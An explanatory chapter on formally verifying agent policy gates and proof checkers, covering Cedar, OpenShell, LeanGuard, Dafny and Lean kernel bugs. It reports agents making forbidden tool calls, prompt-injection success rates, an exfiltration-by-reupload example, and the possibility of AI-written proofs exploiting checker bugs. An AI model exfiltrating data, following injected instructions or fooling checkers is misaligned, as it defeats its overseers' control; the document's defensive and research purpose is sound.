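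AI models also miss bugs that fuzzers find. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared an AI tool and a fuzzer that Google regularly uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the AI tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Because this comparison tends to understate the overlap, Groß also ran dedicated experiments, which put it at about 60%. On either figure, each tool found a substantial number of vulnerabilities the other missed, and Groß recommends using both.

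## Model checking and the difference between a model and the running code

Tests and fuzzers only sample a component's inputs, whereas a model checker searches every behaviour of a model, or every behaviour up to a bound. This suits fault (b) of the refund gate, which two ordinary requests can trigger if the gate processes them in a certain order.

### States, steps and the counterexample trace

A model consists of states and transitions, which are steps from one state to another. A state records everything the model tracks at one moment. In a model of the gate, the state holds the day's total and how far each request has got.

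Suppose the total is still zero when requests A and B arrive together, each for $300. The gate handles each request in two steps. In the check step, it reads the total and tests whether another $300 would keep it within $500. In the record step, it adds $300 to the total and approves the refund. If the check fails, the gate refuses the request and the record step does nothing. A request's check always comes before its record step, which leaves six possible orderings:

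| Order of steps | Refunds approved |
|---|---|
| A checks, A records, B checks, B records | $300 |
| B checks, B records, A checks, A records | $300 |
| A checks, B checks, A records, B records | $600 |
| A checks, B checks, B records, A records | $600 |
| B checks, A checks, A records, B records | $600 |
| B checks, A checks, B records, A records | $600 |

The gate breaks the limit in the four orderings where both checks come before either record step.

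A model checker begins in the initial state and takes every step that is possible there. It does the same from each state it reaches, until it finds no new ones. In every state it tests the property, here that the approved refunds never exceed $500. When the property fails, the checker prints a counterexample trace, which is the sequence of steps that led to the failure:

1. A's check reads a total of $0 and passes.
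2. B's check reads a total of $0 and passes.
3. The gate records A, and the total becomes $300.
4. The gate records B, and the total becomes $600.

The trace shows an engineer what to repair, whereas the shop's accounts would show only that one day's refunds came to $600.

Even here, the property has to count the approvals themselves rather than rely on the recorded total. Suppose the record step stores the sum that the check step worked out, instead of adding $300 to the current total. Both requests then store $300. The shop pays out $600 while the recorded total stays at $300, so a property about the recorded total would pass.

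A property that must hold in every state is a safety property. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as an answer to every request. A finite trace is enough to refute a safety property. To refute a liveness property, the checker looks for a way the system can stop or loop forever without the required event happening.

A change that enforces a safety property can break a liveness property. The engineers could repair fault (b) with a lock that lets only one request at a time through both steps. Only the first two orderings in the table would then be possible, and both respect the limit. But if the process handling A crashes while it holds the lock, B may wait forever, which violates the liveness property even though the safety property still holds.

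Some failures fit neither category well. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* describes systems that, once overloaded, don't recover until the load falls far below normal, often because clients keep retrying. AWS studies these failures with simulations, some of which reuse the models its engineers wrote for model checking.

### How fast the orderings multiply

With *n* simultaneous requests there are 2*n* steps, which could occur in (2*n*)! orders. For each request, half of these orders put the record step before the check, which is impossible. Halving once per request gives

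number of orderings = (2*n*)! / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

There are 6 possible orderings for two requests, 113,400 for five and about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> for ten. A program that tried a million orderings a second would need about 75 years to try all of them for ten requests.

A model checker can do better because it records the states it has visited, and many orderings pass through the same state. Once A and B have both passed their checks, it no longer matters which went first. In this model each request is waiting, checked, approved or refused, and the total follows from the number approved, so *n* requests have at most 4<sup>*n*</sup> states. Two requests can reach only 11 states, and ten can reach at most 1,048,576, few enough for a computer to check easily.

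The number of states still grows exponentially, and every detail added to the model, such as crashes or a second server, multiplies it again. Engineers call this state explosion. They usually respond by checking a small instance, with perhaps three requests or three servers, and a pass covers only that instance. If each refund in the example were for $100, a model with up to five requests would pass because five refunds fit within the limit, and the fault would appear only with a sixth. Many design mistakes show up in small instances, but this is a rule of thumb, and engineers have to choose the instance with the property in mind.

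### Checking a design before the code exists

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed the language TLA+ for describing designs in this way. An engineer writes down the initial states, the permitted steps and the properties in mathematical notation, and a model checker called TLC searches the states. This requires no program code, so the engineer can find mistakes before anyone builds the system.

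AWS engineers started with TLA+, but many found its mathematical style hard to learn. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language in which programmers describe a system as state machines that exchange messages. The S3 storage team used P when it changed S3 so that a read always returns the latest write. According to *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, the work removed "several design-level bugs" early in development. The article gives no bug counts for this or any other project, so it shows that the method finds real mistakes in expert designs but not how many it finds or misses.

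It does give a number for one other benefit. When engineers modelled how the Aurora database commits transactions, they found a way to commit them in 1.5 network round trips instead of 2 without giving up any safety property.

A design model leaves out whatever its writer considers irrelevant. The model of the refund gate has no text parser, no order numbers and no store credit, so it cannot contain faults (a), (c) or (d). Once the engineers add the lock, the model passes, but the gate still crashes on a malformed amount and can still be bypassed.

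### Checking real code up to a bound

Bounded model checkers work on the code itself. CBMC does this for C, and Kani, which builds on CBMC, does it for Rust. The engineer writes a harness much like a fuzzer's but leaves the inputs open, so that the order number, for instance, can be any 32-bit integer. The tool translates the program into a logical formula, in which assignments become equations and branches become conditions. It then adds the requirement that an assertion fail and passes the formula to a solver. Any solution gives an input that makes the program violate the assertion.

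If the shop wrote its gate in Rust, Kani would probably find fault (c) quickly. The comparison with the special order number is one of the equations, so the solver can work out that number directly, while random testing would need about 12.9 billion tries to hit it. As with fuzzing, the engineers must first state the daily limit as an assertion.

Loops are harder because the formula has to be finite and a loop may run any number of times, so the tool copies the loop body a fixed number of times. Suppose the gate's parser loops once for each character of the amount, and the engineers set the bound at ten. A pass then means that no input violates an assertion in a run of at most ten iterations. If the parser crashes only on an eleventh character, the check misses fault (a).

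The tools can also check that the bound is high enough, by adding an "unwinding assertion" that the loop never runs an eleventh time. If this passes as well, the result covers inputs of every length. The gate's engineers could make the assertion pass by refusing any amount longer than ten characters before it reaches the parser. If they switch the assertion off instead, the result doesn't cover longer amounts.

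AWS used Kani on Firecracker, which runs virtual machines and isolates them from the host computer. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* reports that the team proved key properties of the code that emulates hardware such as network cards and disks for the virtual machines. Like an agent's sandbox, this code sits between untrusted and trusted software. The article states that the properties hold whatever the untrusted software does, but it doesn't list the properties or any loop bounds.

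Unlike TLC, Kani analyses the source code that the engineers deploy, but its harness usually covers a small piece of the system. A harness that calls the gate once with an open request would miss fault (b), because there is no second request to interfere.

### Connecting the design to the deployed program

If a model that includes a lock passes model checking, that doesn't show that the programmer remembered to write the lock in the code. Unless someone tests whether the running program matches the model, the match depends entirely on the people who wrote them.

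In 2023 AWS built a tool for this called PObserve. It takes logs from a running system, in tests or in production, and checks afterwards whether the P model allows the recorded behaviour. If the refund gate logged each of its steps and two requests overlapped, the log could list two checks followed by two record steps, which the model with the lock forbids. But PObserve can check only behaviour that occurred and was logged. On a day when no requests overlapped, the log would match the model even if the code had no lock. By the time PObserve finds a violation in production, the money has already been paid out.

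Deterministic simulation can produce the unlucky order in advance. Engineers run the real code on a simulator that controls the order of the threads, the timing and the delivery of messages. They can replay orderings that caused trouble before, choose orderings at random or, in a small case, try all of them. If the simulator picked among the gate's six orderings with equal probability, the chance of ten runs all missing fault (b) would be about 1 in 59,000. An ordinary test might miss it for years, because two requests rarely arrive within the few milliseconds in which the fault can occur. AWS has open-sourced some of its tools for this kind of testing, including Shuttle and Turmoil.

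### Querying an agent's policy with a solver

An SMT solver checks whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. It returns "satisfiable", usually with an example, "unsatisfiable" if no such values exist, or "unknown" if it can't determine the answer. To check a policy, an engineer writes a formula that describes a violation, and the policy passes if the formula is unsatisfiable. If the policy applies to each request separately, there are no sequences of steps to search, and one query can cover infinitely many requests.

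Companies now apply this to the policies that constrain agents, partly because AI systems have begun to write those policies. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for policies written in its Common Expression Language and warns that an AI-written policy may pass the existing tests but fail on other inputs. In one example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. A rewritten version omits a pair of brackets, and the verifier finds that it also allows port 443 outside production. Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes an AWS service with a similar purpose, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls.

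NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, has policies that set which programs may contact which servers and what they may do there. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, explains how a solver can judge changes to an agent's permissions and begins with a containment query, which tests whether one policy stays within another. Suppose the operator's maximum policy lets a program read anything on GitHub's programming interface under the path "/repos/NVIDIA/", using the method GET. The agent proposes a policy that lets the same program post new issues at "/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues", using the method POST. The query asks for an action *x* such that

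the proposal allows *x*, and the maximum does not allow *x*

With the two policies filled in, this becomes

method = POST and path = "/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues", and not (method = GET and path begins with "/repos/NVIDIA/")

The formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns the POST request as the action that exceeds the maximum. If the agent had asked only to read the list of issues, the first half of the formula would require the method GET and a path under "/repos/NVIDIA/", and the second half would rule out that combination, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable". That result would guarantee that the proposal allows no action the maximum forbids, among all the actions the model can represent. The maximum itself could still be badly chosen, and reading the issues could still do harm.

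A solver can find only the violations that its model can describe. For example, a policy may allow only reads through GitHub's API but also let the program git connect to GitHub. Git uses its own protocol, which the rules about GET and POST don't cover, so an agent with a suitable access token can still change the code. OpenShell's prover looks for such gaps. *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026) lists the two questions the prover answers: whether data can leave the sandbox, and whether the agent can write when the policy is meant to be read-only. The solver can find the route through git only if somebody has described what git can do, and the first version included descriptions of nine programs and one API. If a description is wrong, the solver can return a correct "unsatisfiable" for a formula that doesn't match the real program.

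Such omissions matter more when nobody reviews the result. *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (2026), a draft change to OpenShell, lets an agent propose a narrow addition to its own policy after a refusal. If the prover reports no new findings, the system approves the addition in about a second. Otherwise, a person decides.

### What "unsatisfiable" guarantees in Cedar Analysis

Solvers cannot settle some formulas. Cedar's designers left loops and stored state out of the language so that tools can always translate a policy into a formula that a solver can, in principle, decide. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as one reason OpenShell is adopting Cedar.

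Cedar Analysis is AWS's open-source toolkit for such queries. An example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concerns an agent that grants bulk discounts. Let *q* be the number of items in an order, and let *L* mean that the order contains a limited-edition product. Somebody edits the exception in the policy:

- old policy: allow if *q* ≥ 50, unless *L*
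- new policy: allow if *q* ≥ 50, unless *L* and *q* > 200

The tool reports that the new policy is "more permissive", although the extra condition looks like a tightening. To compare the policies, it can first search for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. That formula simplifies to "*L* and 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200", which is satisfiable, for instance by an order of 73 limited-edition items. The reverse query searches for a request that the old policy allows and the new one refuses. The old policy allows an order only if *q* ≥ 50 and *L* is false, while the new one refuses an order of that size only if *L* is true, so this second formula is unsatisfiable.

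AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* promises that a confirmed property holds "for all possible scenarios". Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, states the conditions more exactly. For the discount policy, "unsatisfiable" means that the new policy refuses no request that the old one allows, provided that:

- the request and its data have the types that the application declared;
- the data is well formed, which means that every user or object it mentions exists and no group contains itself, even indirectly;
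- the solver itself is correct.

Torlak notes that, without the condition about missing objects, incomplete data could violate nearly every interesting property, so the analysis rules such data out. The guarantee therefore does not cover an application that passes incomplete data to Cedar at run time. AWS also proved in Lean that the translation from policies to formulas is correct, but the production service runs a version rewritten in Rust, which AWS tests daily against the Lean original.

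Under the same conditions, Cedar Analysis always produces a real counterexample when the answer is "satisfiable". By contrast, Zelkova, which answers about a billion queries a day on AWS's older access policies, can report a violation that cannot occur, though it never misses a real one. Google's verifier returns "inconclusive" if a suspected violation depends on a function that it doesn't model. It also searches nested data only to a depth that the user sets, which limits its claim of certainty over infinitely many inputs much as a loop bound would.

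Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. It made 1,527 queries in about 23 seconds. In each of three applications, it reported two policies that had no effect because another policy already covered them. Torlak calls these potential authoring mistakes and does not describe any as a security hole. The result shows that the analysis is fast and finds subtle overlaps. It gives little idea of how many faults to expect in practice, partly because published examples are likely to be tidier than a large company's policies.

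Some checks need no requirement from the user. AWS's service for agents looks for policies that can never allow anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It also finds permissions that a prohibition cancels completely. But these checks would accept the AWS policy that wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500, because it contains no contradiction. A solver finds that mistake only if someone writes the requirement as a second formula and has the solver search for a refund that the policy refuses even though it meets the requirement.

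### Correct decisions that add up to a violation

A query about single requests does not establish what a series of permitted requests can do. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, criticise Cedar and OpenShell for relying on lists of permitted actions that do not depend on earlier actions. In their example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless report to GitHub. It then overwrites the report with a confidential inventory and repeats the upload command. A monitor has to allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the commands are identical.

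The Tether system labels each file as public or sensitive and passes the label on when a program copies the file. On two sets of recorded agent runs, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. It could not trace some activity, such as what happens inside a database.

The refund gate has the same difficulty. Cedar stores no running total, so the shop's own code would have to supply the total with each request for a Cedar policy to enforce the daily limit. A solver could then prove that the policy never allows a refund when the supplied total plus the amount exceeds $500. In fault (b), both requests arrive with a supplied total of zero, so the policy correctly allows each one and the shop pays out $600.

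## Proof assistants and how far their checkers can be trusted

A solver works automatically but handles only certain kinds of formula, and a model checker usually covers only a small instance. In a proof assistant, an engineer can state almost anything that mathematics can express, such as that the refund gate keeps to its limit over every sequence of requests, however long. But a person or an AI system has to find the proof. Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, is also a programming language, so engineers can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same file.

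### From a definition to a checked proof

The engineer starts with definitions. Suppose the gate handles one request at a time and counts in whole cents, so that the limit is 50,000. If *t* is the total approved so far and *a* is the amount of the next request, the new total is

next(*t*, *a*) = *t* + *a* if *t* + *a* ≤ 50,000, and otherwise *t*

The theorem is that the total, starting from zero, never exceeds 50,000, whatever list of requests arrives. An engineer can prove this by induction. The total starts within the limit, because 0 ≤ 50,000. No single request can then take it over the limit, because the gate approves a request only after checking that the new total is within the limit, and a refused request leaves the total unchanged. Together, these two facts prove the theorem for lists of every length, without running the gate.

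In Lean, the engineer writes the proof with tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on the list", "split into cases" or "finish by arithmetic". Each tactic is a program that builds part of the proof term, and the finished term is a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic language. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is like the type checking that lets a compiler reject a program for passing text to a function that takes a number.

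The kernel checks the proofs that tactics build, so the tactics don't have to be free of bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a bug in an automatic tactic that could treat two ways of writing the same number as different values. In one case the tactic built a faulty proof, which the kernel rejected.

A proof can also rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, including one that makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Adding others is risky. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, axioms that are false or contradict one another "undermine the very foundations of proofs". Any statement, including a false one, can be proved from a contradiction. Lean tracks the axioms behind each theorem and prints the list on request.

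The same list of axioms also shows whether a proof is unfinished. An engineer who has not proved a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean then treats the missing step as an axiom. Lean's editor puts a double blue check mark beside a proved theorem, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark appears even if the theorem relies on another one that contains a "sorry". Anyone who receives a component with a Lean proof should therefore look at the list of axioms first.

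### Why the proof has to deal with the bypass

Fault (c) of the refund gate changes the definition. Let *n* be the order number of the request and *s* the one that the leftover test code lets through. The new total is then

next(*t*, *n*, *a*) = *t* + *a* if *n* = *s* or *t* + *a* ≤ 50,000, and otherwise *t*

The proof again splits into cases. In the case *n* = *s*, the engineer has to show that *t* + *a* is at most 50,000 but knows nothing about *a*. No tactic can finish this case because the claim is false: a refund of $10,000 is a counterexample. Random testing would probably miss this number, but the first proof attempt fails there because a proof must cover every branch of the code, however rarely it runs.

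The engineer can either delete the bypass or prove a weaker theorem about lists that do not contain order *s*. Anyone who reads the weaker theorem will see the exception. Writing "sorry" in place of the proof would make the checker accept the file, but the list of axioms would show it.

As with a design model, the result applies to the running gate only if the definition matches that gate. An engineer who rewrites a Python gate in Lean could leave out the bypass. The definition above handles one request at a time, so it leaves out fault (b).

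### LeanGuard's admission rule and theorem

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents' tool calls that is written in Lean. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call and never writes Lean. Other software intercepts the call, and an adapter looks up the facts the policy needs, such as who owns an order, in the company's records. Text returned by a tool does not count as a fact, so hiding a note there that says the customer has already agreed does not help an attacker get a call through the gate.

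A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. LeanGuard considers those that apply to the proposed call, and its admission rule is

allow, exactly when at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no forbid holds, and no rule produced an error

The last condition is the opposite of Cedar's decision to skip a faulty policy. Without it, a program could permit an action because data is missing. For example, if a rule requires that an order has *not* been cancelled, and the program treats a missing status as "not cancelled", the order satisfies the rule even though nobody knows its status.

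Rules can also refer to the past. A policy can require that the agent looked up a reservation before cancelling it, or that a condition has held since a particular event. LeanGuard records each admitted call before the tool runs, so an action still in progress already counts against any quota. This would prevent fault (b), provided the gate cannot check a second request between admitting the first and recording it.

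To prove the gate correct, the team defined the meaning of the policy language a second time, separately from the code that evaluates it. They used a Lean library for temporal logic, the logic of statements about order in time. The library's operators describe what comes later, so the team arranged the history from newest to oldest, which turns "this happened earlier" into "this will happen eventually". They proved that, for every policy and situation, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the situation satisfies the admission rule under this second definition.

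They also proved the converse, so the gate never refuses a call that the formal policy allows. In Ray's terms, the decision is sound and transparent with respect to the written policy. Lean checks the proofs when the team builds the policy, not while the agent runs, and a script rejects any theorem that depends on "sorry" or on a nonstandard axiom.

### Two conditions that Lean does not check

The theorem is about a function that receives facts and returns a decision, but a company wants a guarantee that the agent cannot make any change the policy denies. Sankar and colleagues derive this guarantee from the theorem, provided that the observations faithfully reflect the real environment and every consequential tool call passes through the monitor.

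The first condition sometimes failed in the team's own experiments. They had no real screen on which a customer could confirm an action, so a language model read the conversation and produced the confirmation. When the team audited suspicious runs, they found wrong confirmations, including one that violated the customer's payment limit. In such cases the gate applies its rules correctly, but the evidence it receives is false.

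AWS meets the second condition by blocking all network traffic that avoids its gateway. An agent with an unrestricted command line could easily break this condition, because one command can do almost anything. LeanGuard refuses calls whose effects it cannot determine. In one set of tests, nearly half of the calls it refused for this reason were general shell commands.

The policy can be wrong too, and the proofs would not reveal a rule that misstates what the company wants. For three customer-service settings, the policy consists of 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them.

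### What LeanGuard prevented and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. In 1,390 runs without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the gate they carried out none, which follows from its design, as with the guardrails of Hong and colleagues. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% with it. When the gate also reported which rule had failed, they completed 70.9%. The difference between that and the rate without the gate could be due to chance, although success on the shop's tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points.

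Lean can also suggest a correction. The team replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. For 88 of them, an automatic search found an allowed alternative, typically in two milliseconds, with a proof that Lean's kernel checked. Most of these alternatives redirected a refund to the original payment method. The running gate does not use this search yet.

A second benchmark, DTap, measures resistance to attack. In a direct injection, the attacker's instructions are in the request to the agent, and in an indirect one they are in data the agent reads. The agents had permission to read records but not to change them.

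| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Phone company only: direct injections that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Phone company only: ordinary tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The gate protects largely by refusing changes of every kind. In travel, finance and law, the agents with the gate completed no ordinary tasks. About half of all the tasks lost were medical ones in which the gate refused to register the patient. The phone company lost no tasks, because its tasks rarely required changes. These results do not show how well LeanGuard would stop attacks under a policy that allows the changes customers need. The percentages are also approximate. About 10% of the runs without the gate and 14% of those with it received no score,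 mostly because the conversation grew too long or the automatic grader failed.

In 289 runs, the attack succeeded even though LeanGuard let through no tool call that changed anything. In 158 of those runs, it let through no tool calls at all. The harm came from what the agent wrote to the user, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for card details under a pretext. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only tool calls. For travel and customer-service attacks that the benchmark scores solely on the agent's reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

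### Proving an agent framework's own code

LeanGuard's proofs cover the gate's decision but not the surrounding software that passes calls to the gate and executes the approved ones. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) extended verification to this kind of software by verifying PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. An agent framework is the software that turns a model's output into actions.

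They used Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer writes down what each piece of code must achieve and an SMT solver tries to prove it. The AI appears in the proof as a procedure with no body, which may return any action the framework offers. Nothing in the argument depends on the model's training, its prompt or its intentions. The proof has two parts:

1. A simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
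2. Every step of the real framework corresponds to a step of the simplified model, with the same action and a matching effect, and if the model's step obeys the policy, so does the framework's.

The framework then obeys the policy at every step, by induction. An AI pipeline wrote the specification, model and proof from PocketFlow's source code, and Dafny's compiler turns the verified version into Python.

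The guarantee holds only if everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the framework's list of actions. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and it is close to LeanGuard's second condition. The proof does not cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, and Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox to contain them. They report no test of how often attacks succeed, so their result cannot be compared with LeanGuard's percentages to show which approach protects better. PocketFlow is also deliberately minimal, and a proof about a large commercial framework would take much more work.

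The trusted computing base of a Dafny proof includes the whole Dafny verifier. Lean's design reduces this part to the kernel, so the kernel's correctness matters even more.

### Kernel bugs in July and August 2026

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight bugs that could let Lean accept a false theorem, most of them in the kernel. People working with AI models had found at least five of the eight. The table below is based on the Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and on the notes for version 4.33.0 mentioned earlier. It also refers to Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, and nanoda, a separate proof checker written in a different language, Rust.

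| Fixed | Found by | Did other checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | Comparator was affected; nanoda did not have the bug |
| By 10 August (three bugs) | Not stated | Comparator was affected by one of the three |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda caught it |
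| 21 August | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August (memory error in Lean's runtime) | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda was not affected |

The second bug attracted the most attention. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Kumar published a "disproof" that contained no "sorry" and that Lean accepted. According to the Lean developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had failed to check part of one unusual kind of definition, so the mistake was in the program and not in Lean's underlying logic. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released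 it the same day.

Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. Someone else had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, shortly before the Lean bug became known. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

People using AI also found soundness bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq) in early 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that researchers had found very few such bugs in Lean over many years, until AI models became good at looking for them. The earlier low count may therefore have reflected how little anyone had searched. But all of these bugs are now fixed, and the kernel has more checks that would stop some related mistakes.

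### The compiled program can disagree with the definition

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean apparently accepting a few lines of code as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the kernel was not at fault. Lean programs have a logical definition, which the kernel reasons about, and compiled code, which the processor runs. In an extreme case, the two gave different answers for one low-level function that cuts a piece out of a text.

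The mismatch can affect a proof only if the proof uses native evaluation, a shortcut in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result. This adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, and Lean records it as an additional axiom. The supposed proof's axiom list included this axiom, so LeanGuard's script, for example, would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report and the mismatch within five days.

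The mismatch matters for a safety component even when every proof is valid. LeanGuard runs as compiled code. If one of its rules had used this function and met the extreme case, the gate could have made the wrong decision, although the theorem would still have been true of the definition.

### Honest proofs, deceptive proofs and independent checkers

How much the kernel bugs matter depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's guide to validating proofs calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if it is built to mislead. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three of the bugs Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for a team that checks only its own code. An honest engineer trying to prove that the gate with the bypass is safe is very unlikely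 to produce such input by accident. For a component like LeanGuard, a wrong rule or a faulty adapter is a much more plausible cause of failure than a kernel bug.

The guide counts unreviewed proofs and programs written by AI as malicious. Fooling the checker might, in principle, be easier for an AI system than proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. That is mildly reassuring about current agents, but a company that lets an agent write the proofs for its safety components has good reason to use the stricter checks.

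The guide describes several levels of checking. The check mark in the editor is enough for everyday work, and the list of axioms a proof uses shows gaps and extra assumptions. The lean4checker tool runs stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that were added without being checked. With comparator, the user writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, compares what it proves with the trusted statement and replays the proof in the kernel. This prevents an author from changing what the theorem means, but a proof that exploits the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof" could still pass.

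Independent checkers reduce that risk. If two checkers each accepted one in a thousand mistaken proofs and their bugs were unrelated, both would accept only one mistaken proof in a million. This calculation fails for a deceptive author, who needs just one proof that exploits a bug in each checker, and Kumar's file was such a proof. Checkers can also share bugs. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the kernel in July because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design. Users therefore need current versions of several checkers with different origins.

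The number of proof checkers has grown quickly, and Breitner counted 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena in December 2026. The Arena tests checkers on valid proofs they should accept and invalid ones they should reject, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. That proof also needs a checker, so con-leche reduces the risk of a programming mistake but doesn't eliminate it.

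In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks from the first day. All 175,187 files compiled, the kernel accepted every one of them on a second pass, and nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean also accepted the proof. Sutherland used a version of Lean that still had the mismatch that Trail of Bits found, but this did not matter because the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms and so could not have used native evaluation.

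The checkers left people with the much smaller task of making sure that the theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Safety components rarely have such a well-known statement to compare with. For LeanGuard, someone has to read the 583 lines of policy and judge whether they express what the shop, the airline and the phone company want.

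## What lies outside a proof

Suppose Lean has checked the theorem about the refund gate: whatever requests arrive, the approved total never exceeds 50,000 cents. The shop wants to know something slightly different, that it will not give away more than $500 a day. Getting from the theorem to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The specification matches what the shop wants.
2. The definition in the proof matches the code that the shop deploys.
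3. The compiler translates that code correctly, and the runtime, which manages memory and files while the program runs, works.
4. The environment, including the network, the disk and the program that calls the gate, behaves as the proof assumes.

The theorem can be true while any of these premises is false, as the gate's faults show. The forgotten store credit (d) makes the first premise false. The simultaneous requests (b) and the test bypass (c) make the second false if the Lean definition leaves them out, and the caller that treats a crash as approval (a) makes the fourth false.

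### Proving less than people want

Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) explains why a collection of formally verified versions, written in many languages, can give unexpected output.

Someone who pads "résumé" with dashes to a width of ten expects four dashes. But Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers called code points to characters, can represent "é" as one code point or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen. With separate accents, the word has eight code points, so the Lean version adds only two dashes. A Hebrew letter with three marks has four code points, so it gets six dashes instead of nine. The Lean and Java versions both have valid proofs, but they give different lengths for the treble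 clef symbol, which the Java version counts as two.

The proofs establish that

length(leftpad(*c*, *n*, *s*)) = max(*n*, length(*s*))

where *c* is the padding character, *n* the width and *s* the text, and "length" is whatever the programming language takes it to be. People who want to line up columns need the text to fill *n* spaces on the screen, which is a stronger property and much harder to prove. The core Unicode specification is 1,243 pages long, and alignment also depends on the font. As Computer Things points out, "|||||" and "MMMMM" both have five characters but often differ in width.

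Fault (d) is simpler. The theorem covers only the total money given out, so it would still hold if the agent gave out $500 in cash and then any amount of store credit.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that during a proof, wrong assumptions "surface as proof obligations that cannot be discharged". This happened with the test bypass. It would not happen with the store credit requirement, because nobody wrote that requirement down and so no step of the proof depends on it.

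Engineers can look for missing requirements by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether the proof then fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this with IronFleet, a verified library that keeps copies of a program on several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code ignores the second copy. The researchers changed seven lines so that it no longer did, and the code still passed verification because the specification didn't require duplicates to be ignored. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the result allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

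IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include ignoring duplicates. They added a comment to the code saying so. The unmodified code did ignore duplicates, so users were not affected, but the verifier would not have caught a later programming mistake that removed this protection. A refund gate with the same omission might pay a customer $100 twice and still stay within its daily limit.

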